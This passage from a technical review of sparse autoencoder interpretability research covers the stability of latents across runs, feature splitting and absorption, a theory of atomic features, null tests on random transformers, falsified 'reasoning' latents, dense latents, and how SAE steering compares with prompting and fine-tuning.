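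Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. At about the same L0 as a TopK SAE, a ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents and 81 per cent stable ones, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. The more stable design is not necessarily the more accurate one, because a training penalty can push every run towards the same distortion.

SAEs learn to reconstruct activations accurately long before their latents stabilise. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference by 25 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's standard, a BatchTopK SAE shared only 2 per cent of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million.

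On a looser test, which requires only that the encoder and the decoder give a latent the same partner, the figures were 67 and 83 per cent. Passing it means little, since one pair that passed joined a latent for medical words to one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same index number. That would be unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, runs with independent starts would probably agree less.

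### Splitting and composition

Changing the size of the dictionary changes what the latents stand for. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, they found three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would yield a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide further). To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had the information and now represents it twice.

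Larger SAEs add information as well as dividing up what smaller ones contain. In an SAE with 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and on those inputs the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the rise in the larger SAE's error.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 dictionary directions of another SAE, treating each direction as an activation. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Smith's example of coloured shapes suggests why an SAE would learn such compounds. Representing a blue square takes one active latent if the SAE has a latent for "blue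 square", but two if it has separate latents for "blue" and "square".

The meta-SAE shows that many latents share components, but it doesn't show that those components are the true units. It left 45 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions unexplained. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini chose the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the four wrong options were random, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. Splitting a direction into parts also doesn't show that later layers of the model use those parts separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 latents, so the experiments don't show what much larger ones would find.

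### Absorption

Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognise. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has separate latents for tokens that start with "L" and with "l", and together they cover the tokens that a single latent would. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent seems to work but doesn't fire on some of the tokens it should.

*A is for Absorption* illustrates this with the token "short". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "short" by a direction *h*, and that the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Most tokens that start with S have only the component *s*, while "short" has *s* + *h*. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents for "short".

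As with the two dog breeds, merging uses one fewer active latent and keeps the reconstruction exact. The "short" latent points along *s* + *h*, and the "starts with S" latent stays off for that token. A simple encoder can do this. If the encoder row for "starts with S" is *s* − *h*, its reading is 1 for the other S tokens and 0 for "short". The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that is active on every S token except "short".

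In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with that of a probe for "starts with S", but its value was about five times latent 6510's usual value, which compensated for the weak alignment. Ablating latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" when it was asked for the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it had no significant effect, so the latent for the word had also been carrying the information about its first letter.

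The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Raising L0 made the first-letter latents also activate on tokens that start with other letters. None of the SAEs did the task as well as a simple probe. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extended the measurement to partial absorption and to cases where several latents absorb the feature together. A deception latent with such gaps would look right on the passages that activate it most but still miss particular cases.

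### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

Minimizing reconstruction error can distort latents even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together. For example, suppose an SAE has one latent for two features, "cold" and "snow", whose directions are at right angles. "Cold" is always present, and "snow" is present half the time. If the latent points along "cold", it can't reconstruct "snow", and the average squared error is 0.50. Tilting it to 0.85 "cold" plus 0.53 "snow" reduces the error to 0.19, so training produces the mixture.

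The chosen L0 also affects which features an SAE finds. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, on artificial data with an average of 11 features active at once, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model.

### The case for atomic features

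In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that all this variation is compatible with a single true set of features. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

*f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's activation for an input *x*. The *M* columns of *A* are the feature directions, and *z*(*x*) lists the features' strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most *K* are above zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different lists of strengths, each with at most *K* above zero, never give the same activation. Formally, for some fixed γ above zero, ‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries. The limit is 2*K* because subtracting one list of strengths from another can leave that many non-zero entries.

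Peng and colleagues prove that any dictionary that meets the same condition on distinctness as this one and describes every activation exactly must use at least *K* features for some input. If it has fewer than *M* directions, it must use at least 2*K* for some input. If it has exactly *M* directions and uses at most *K* features at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use *K* features at a time, such as one with extra directions for common combinations.

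The proof also requires every set of *K* features to occur together, in proportions varied enough that their strengths do not all fall within a few lower-dimensional spaces. If *K* is 2, "tree" and "sidewalk" must occur together in more than a few fixed ratios. Smith's coloured shapes violate this condition because no shape is both red and blue, and they can also be described using nine directions with only one active at a time. Dogs and animals violate it too, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". The theorem therefore does not cover some of the cases that had made uniqueness doubtful.

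A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that have fewer latents (*m*) than the model has features. If such an SAE has the right sparsity and an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature that is common enough compared with all the features beyond the *m* most common. As *m* grows, the SAE keeps the common features and adds rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who has a limited vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save space, but to describe a tree alone, the person would need both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". That is as many words to learn as "tree" and "sidewalk", and more words to say. If trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart, the person has a reason to name them separately.

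The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the prevalence of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size *m*. Making the dictionary 32 times as large would then increase that number less than sixfold. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies, in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is. It guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs, though their directions can vary. The theorem is compatible with absorption because the two results rest on different assumptions about feature strength. The merged latent for "short" is exact only if *s* and *h* always occur in the same ratio. If the ratio varies, no single direction can reproduce every activation, and merging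 reduces accuracy. Peng and colleagues assume that parent and child strengths vary widely relative to each other. In the main artificial experiment in *A is for Absorption*, every active feature had a strength of 1, so merging did not reduce accuracy. The ratio may be nearly constant for "short", because its spelling never changes, but it may vary more for features such as "animal" and "dog".

### Tests of the atomic theory

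Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which a computer can use to find texts with similar content. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, at the usual threshold of 0.7. When the researchers compared latents by their activity on texts instead of by their directions, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent.

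They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across collections. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. So similarity between the collections alone does not explain the overlap. However, principal components are a weak baseline, because small changes in the data can rotate components that account for similar amounts of variation.

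The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a larger dictionary. In the Gemini SAEs, the best latent for words that start with "a" fired on 96 per cent of the words that start with "ab" when the dictionary had 512 latents. That fell to 24 per cent with 2,048 latents and rose to 95 per cent with 131,072. Peng and colleagues explain the dip using pets as an example. If the dictionary had only one latent for p-related features such as dogs and cats, it would stand for "pet" in general. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither covers all pets. With three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own.

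Their larger SAEs also had more active latents, 128 at the largest sizes compared with 32 at the smallest. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest, the dip disappeared. The splitting may therefore come more from too strict a limit on active latents than from too small a dictionary.

The theorems assume the linear representation hypothesis, but confirming their predictions does not prove it, because other theories could also predict some overlap. The tests used embedding models rather than chat models, and Peng and colleagues list residual streams as a next step.

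### When do two latents count as the same?

All these percentages depend on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three definitions: similar directions, activity on the same inputs, and similar effects on the model's output. They prove that even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly, two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have directions at right angles. The pieces of a split latent are an example of the first case.

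Suvorikova and colleagues measure what share of each latent in one SAE matches each latent in another. Their method weights each latent by its average squared value, then divides that weight among the other SAE's latents so that the total mismatch is nearly as low as possible. Two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 99 per cent of one latent's weight to the other, but this made up only 55 per cent of the other's weight, a difference that yes-or-no matching would not show.

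They also found that the weakest latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the mismatch between runs. In larger tests on three small models, these latents carried about 10 per cent of the total weight but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch. The strongest latents carried half the weight and accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the latents which fail to reappear matter less.

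Redundant latents further complicate the counts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found latents with nearly identical directions. If one SAE has five copies of a direction and another has three, one-to-one pairing leaves two copies without a true partner, while a rule that accepts the nearest latent matches all five. The latents that account for the largest share of total activation were more redundant and harder to interpret. The ten most frequently active latents in an SAE, out of thousands, typically supplied about 8 per cent of the activation on an input, and more than 30 per cent in some SAEs. An average score that counts every latent equally gives these ten almost no weight.

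### How far the results conflict

The main studies used the same threshold of 0.7 but varied different things:

| Study | What differed between the SAEs | What had to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Random start | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Random start | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Random start | Decoder | About 75% on average |
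| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 50 million or 500 million training tokens | Encoder and decoder | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | 4,096 latents or any larger size | Decoder | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Training text | Decoder | 26–59% |

These differences explain much of the apparent conflict. Peng and colleagues' figure of about 70 per cent is for a small dictionary, which should contain mostly common features, and each of its latents can be matched with any of up to 131,072 others. It does not show that a second run would reproduce 70 per cent of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent amounts to about 39,000 shared latents in the Llama SAEs, compared with about 14,000 in the Pythia SAEs, so the lower percentage does not show that large dictionaries have less in common. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it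 fits the recovery principle, which implies that larger dictionaries should share more latents but a smaller percentage of their total.

The results of Leask and colleagues fit the theory better than their title suggests. Under the theory, small SAEs should be incomplete, and large ones should contain compounds if too few latents are active. The SAE they broke into parts had an L0 of about 42. The disagreement is over whether a wide enough dictionary with a suitable L0 would separate the compounds, and nobody has tested this on the residual stream of a large chat model.

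The findings on sparsity conflict more seriously. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that allowing more active latents reduces splitting, but in both studies of random starts, TopK SAEs became less repeatable as the number of active latents rose. In GPT-2, going from 32 to 80 active latents raised the unstable share from 5 to 12 per cent and lowered the stable share from 62 to 50 per cent. Eighty may already be too many for that layer, or there may be no setting that avoids both splitting and instability. Training wide SAEs from several random starts at several values of L0 would help show which is true.

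The size of the repeatable core is also uncertain. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) retrained an SAE with about 65,000 latents seven times, each time carrying over a core of the latents that contributed most to next-token predictions. Only 197 latents survived the final selection. The researchers chose candidates only from the core and the smallest nested group, so 197 is not a count of the model's features. They also copied the encoder directions from one run to the next and froze them, so the result doesn't show that new runs rediscovered the 197.

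The evidence suggests that different runs recover some of the same latents, but that many other latents depend on the run. The shared set is larger than early results suggested, at least for common features. But a researcher who has trained only one SAE cannot tell from a latent's label whether other runs would recover it, so a claim about an individual latent needs a second run.

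## Would the same evidence appear if the features were meaningless?

A latent that reappears in every run may still come from the text or the autoencoder rather than from anything the model has learned. Researchers check for this with null tests, in which they run the whole method on something that cannot contain what they are looking for and see whether the scores fall. If the scores stay high, a high score on the real model is not evidence of learned features.

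### The dead salmon

The best-known example comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content. This happened because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 10,000 regions and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant.

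*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, SAEs and circuit methods have all produced plausible results on networks with random weights. It proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. A claim that a latent stands for dogs depends on the sample of text, the choice of layer and the random initialization, just as an estimate of average height depends on who was measured. Researchers would say what their explanation should predict, report how much it varies between samples and runs, check whether other explanations fit equally well, and compare their explanation with a null model.

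Researchers repeat the analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one. If *b* copies do, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). With 20 copies, none of which reaches the real network's score, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer distinguished positive sentences from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Presumably, words such as "awful" are enough to identify the sentiment, and a random network preserves information about which words it received. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies.

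The conclusion from such a test depends on the null model. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations on their names. This time, the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did clearly better at that point, so they add geographical information. If the baseline had been guessing, all of the geographical information would have seemed to come from the trained layers, including what was already in the embeddings.

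### Autoencoders for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three null versions of each. The first had the weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and the third did too, except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the activations held no consistent information about the text.

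They trained TopK SAEs on all of these and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE. To test a label, they marked tokens in a passage and asked Llama whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. Added prediction loss isn't useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

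An SAE trained on a random network can get high label scores because the network still gives each token its own vector. For example, the SAE can learn a latent for the word "terrier", and the label "terrier" will be correct.

Heap and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are 0. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change but *z* does not, so an SAE may be able to recover *z* from either *x* or *Wx*. Sparse structure in language could therefore pass through a random network. Random networks may also create some sparse structure themselves. In small experiments, random MLPs made their inputs easier to reconstruct with few latents, even when the inputs were pure noise. Heap and colleagues do not say which effect matters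 more.

The entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens did separate trained models from random ones. Entropy is 0 if a latent is only ever active on one token, and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers depended less on particular words. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is, but it shows a difference that the label scores do not.

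Model size and the type of data also matter. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low label scores, and the gap between random and trained versions closed only in larger models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap for a one-layer transformer. For chess models, SAEs recovered meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because rare words often match rare concepts, whereas an important idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. They argue only that an average label score cannot show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

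### Artificial data with known features

Another approach is to build activations from known features and see whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the total number of features and the number active at a time.

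When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred up to about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Common features also come first in Peng and colleagues' theory, but it concerns dictionaries too small to hold every feature, and this one was large enough.

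A dictionary can therefore reach the same explained variance whether it finds nearly half of the features or less than a tenth of them, which seriously weakens reconstruction as evidence that the dictionary is correct.

It is less clear how far the recovery rates apply to real models, because the artificial task is very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their interference typically shifts the reading for an absent feature by about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then have readings above 1, twice the number of features present. The task has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B had one active latent for every 14 (an L0 of 160 in 2,304 dimensions).

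TopK recovered the features despite the crowding when all features were equally common. The researchers credit its strict limit on the number of active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also came closest to the true directions on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. But it had no advantage in their tests on real activations, so they do not recommend it on this basis.

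### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its dictionary directions at their random starting values and trains only the encoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or more.
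- The *frozen encoder* keeps random encoder rows and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use the best latent or the best five latents. The editing score comes from RAVEL, the benchmark for edits to single facts.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing score |
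|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen decoder's latents scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would score 0.5.

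The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it uses the best baseline for each measure, which is the soft-frozen decoder for labels and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so the comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

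The editing scores also need a baseline. RAVEL averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None of the dictionaries seems to allow useful edits at that layer, so the test cannot rank them there.

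### How random is "near random"?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but its directions have more freedom than the name suggests. Let *r* be a direction's random starting value, with length 1. After training, the direction can be

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction of length 1 at right angles to *r*. The squared length of *d* is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so training can choose where to put 36 per cent of it. If *u* is the direction of one of the model's features, the latent's similarity to that feature is 0.6. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.6 is far beyond anything chance would produce.

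Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of aligning with a given feature. This is correct for exact alignment, but a direction can align strongly with a feature without matching it exactly.

Their results suggest that this freedom matters. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves about 10 per cent of the squared length free, explained variance fell to 69 per cent and the editing score to 0.68. When they froze the directions, using the same kind of random start, the two measures fell further, to 43 per cent and 0.56. A small amount of movement accounts for much of the performance on these measures. Probing accuracy changed little, and was slightly higher with frozen directions than at any of the softer limits.

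Which half of the SAE is frozen also matters, because label scores and probing results depend on when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn, so good results on these two measures are weak evidence that learning is unnecessary. The frozen encoder is a harder test, and it did worse than the trained SAE on both measures. Because all three baselines use activations from a trained Gemma model, they test the effect of training the SAE rather than the effect of training the language model, which the random transformers test.

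### Weak measures and empty dictionaries

A result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If near-random directions and learned directions both tend to give label scores of about 0.9, such a score should neither raise nor lower the odds that the directions are meaningful. The frozen baselines therefore show that some popular measures are weak, not that trained dictionaries lack meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs.

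Some measures are noisy even before any comparison with a null model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. For single-latent probing, two scores had to differ by about 3.5 percentage points before the gap was reliable. The frozen decoder in the table above is 2.9 points behind the trained SAE, although those figures are averages over three runs and so somewhat less noisy. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and needs a gap of only 0.4 points. Repeating the frozen comparison with it would help show whether the difference is real.

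Two other measures had a worse problem than noise. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male. Researchers then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating a few latents damages the probe for one category without damaging the probes for related ones.

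Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures differed between the SAEs by more than chance, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. The experiments on artificial data had already shown that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether the features are correct.

### Latents for "reasoning"

Researchers can also try to refute an individual latent's label. Several groups have reported latents for reasoning, which they found by comparing activity on step-by-step solutions with activity on other text. But step-by-step solutions contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let us", so a latent that detects those phrases would pass the same test.

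In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 latents in each SAE that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into the web text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, 45 to 90 per cent of the latents became significantly more active, including those with small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 per cent showed a large effect.

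The group also looked more closely at 248 of the latents that barely responded to the inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample. Some used a similar style but involved no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opened with "Okay, the biggest issue". Others kept the reasoning but changed the wording. Using all the evidence, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

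The sparsity penalty may be one explanation. Suppose that reasoning text adds a component of size 1 along a single direction for the word "wait", and another component of size 1 that depends on the argument and is spread evenly over 100 directions, with size 0.1 along each. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, shrinkage subtracts 0.2 from every latent's value and sets any value below 0.2 to 0. The latent for "wait" keeps a value of 0.8, and the component that depends on the argument disappears. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but only for an idealised dictionary, so their proof shows how the problem could arise without establishing that it did.

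To count as genuine, a latent had to ignore text that merely sounded like reasoning and stay active when the wording changed, through up to ten rounds of attempts by a capable model to break it. This standard is strict, and many useful latents might fail it. The result would mean more if latents for something uncontroversial, such as French text, passed the same test. It also doesn't rule out that the model being studied represents reasoning across many latents at once, as the example with 100 directions would suggest. But the label "reasoning" clearly needs more support than a difference in activity between two collections of text.

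### Dense latents

Some latents that look like artifacts have turned out to reflect real structure. One example is dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. SAEs are supposed to find sparse features, so some researchers have treated dense latents as a training fault and added penalties to remove them.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training procedure produces dense latents by itself. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed everything along the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. If training alone produced dense latents, they should have reappeared, but the new SAE had almost none. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, and dense latents appeared as before.

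The dense latents tended to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if the model has a quantity that can be positive or negative, since an SAE needs one latent for each sign. The researchers found that some dense latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which a model might need to know at every token. In layer 25, about a fifth of them raised or lowered the chance that the next token would start with a particular letter. Another pair was related to how uncertain the model was about the next token, and removing its direction made the model's predictions more confident.

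The retraining experiment shows that the activations contain something dense, but not that the model learned it. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a random transformer, whose activations could also vary strongly along a few directions. The effect on the model's confidence is better evidence that the trained model uses at least one of these directions. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even if the dense directions are real as a group, the individual latents may divide them up incorrectly.

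One group of dense latents would probably do badly on a label test, even though the model may use them, because their meaning seems to change from text to text and no single description would fit them. In one passage, a pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for someone to buy it, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering towards one latent in a pair often moved the model's continuation towards the topic that latent had followed in that passage. For the most responsive pairs, a language model judging the continuations could not tell which latent they matched in 53 to 80 per cent of cases when its examples came from other passages, compared with about 2 to 5 per cent when they came from the same passage. A latent can therefore have a low label score and still reflect real structure, just as latents from a random network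 can score highly.

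## Do extracted features control what the model does?

Most of the evidence so far concerns when a latent is active, which depends on its encoder row. Changing the latent's value changes how much of its dictionary direction is passed to later layers. In most designs the training loss doesn't take the model's output into account, so a latent can be active on every passage about dogs even if its direction has no effect on later layers.

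Researchers can study a latent through the texts that activate it (input-side evidence) or through how the model's predictions change when they alter it (output-side evidence). *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two contrasting latents in Gemma 2. One, in layer 8, was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, was activated by words that did not overlap with the words its direction promoted, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

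Labels based on activating texts work better for latents that detect something in the input than for latents that affect the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a latent that made a model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple theme. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that labels from activating texts often miss a latent's effect on the output, and that adding evidence from the output gave the best results on both input and output tests.

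### Adding and removing a latent

To clamp a latent, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation *x*. They set one latent to a chosen value α, decode the result, add back the error term and let the model continue. Everything except the one latent cancels out, so the new activation is

*x* + (α − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the latent's original value and *d*ᵢ its direction. A simpler form of steering adds a fixed multiple of *d*ᵢ, whatever the latent's value. Ablation is clamping with α = 0, which subtracts *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

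Suppose a latent has a value of 5. Clamping it to 20 adds 15 times its direction, and ablating it subtracts 5 times its direction. On a token where the latent is inactive, clamping adds 20 times its direction, but ablation changes nothing. Steering can therefore work through a latent that never activates without intervention.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. It tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, so each had a latent that supposedly stood for it. The steered model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

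A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the same scoring and gives two examples. A model with a "China" latent clamped was asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama. It wrote a guide to Beijing, which scored 0. A model with an "alcohol" latent clamped was asked for the French for "good evening". Its answer, "Bonsoir" followed by a reminder to drink responsibly, scored 1.5.

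The simplest alternative direction was a difference of means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues also tested two kinds of light fine-tuning. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. The detection scores below give the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

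| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

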